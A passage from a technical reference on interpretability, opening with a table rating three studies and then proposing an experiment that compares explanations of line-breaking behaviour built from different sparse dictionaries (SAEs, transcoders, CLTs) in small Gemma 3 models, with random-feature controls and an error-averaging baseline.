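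| Count each path once | Not attempted | Not attempted, but the two are treated as views of one thing | Not attempted, and many features are in both graphs |
| Say where causes interact | Partly met by lookup features | Met for the main attention heads | Mostly not met, because attention is frozen |
| State how much is unexplained | Not met | Partly met by a list of open questions | Not met |
| Predict a new intervention | Possible but not tested | Partly met, with new heads found and the illusion confirmed | Partly met, for the probe's score but not for the token |

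A second description of the same behavior clearly improved the explanation only in the line-breaking study, and even there nobody compared the combined explanation with the best one a single dictionary could give. The probe study benefited in a different way, by using one dictionary to answer a second question.

### An experiment on the gain from a second dictionary

Line breaking would be a good behavior for a direct comparison, since even very small models can do it and researchers know the correct position and width for every prompt. The smaller Gemma 3 models would be suitable because SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs are all available for them. The design, again this reference's own, extends the earlier procedure for comparing two dictionaries. Researchers would use half of the prompts to develop one explanation from each dictionary and one from a combination, with the same limits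 on time and number of nodes for each explanation. They would then compare how well each explanation predicts the effects of interventions on the other half, with attention running normally. The effects could be measured as changes in the difference between the line break's logit and the next word's logit.

The interventions need a control, because removing many features at once can disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable one, which matches each group of removed features with the same number of random features from the same layers. An explanation should predict the difference between the effects of removing the two groups.

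The combination should also compete with more than its own parts. Averaging two imperfect predictions often improves them, even if they come from dictionaries of the same kind. Suppose two CLTs, trained from different random starting values, each predict the change in the logit with a typical error of 1.0. If their errors are independent and equally large, the average of their predictions has a typical error of

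√(1.0² + 1.0²) / 2 ≈ 0.71

In that case, a score of 0.71 from a CLT and an SAE together would show only that two predictions are better than one. The combination would show that different kinds of dictionary contribute different information only if it outperformed both the pair of CLTs and a single larger CLT trained with as much compute as the CLT and the SAE together.
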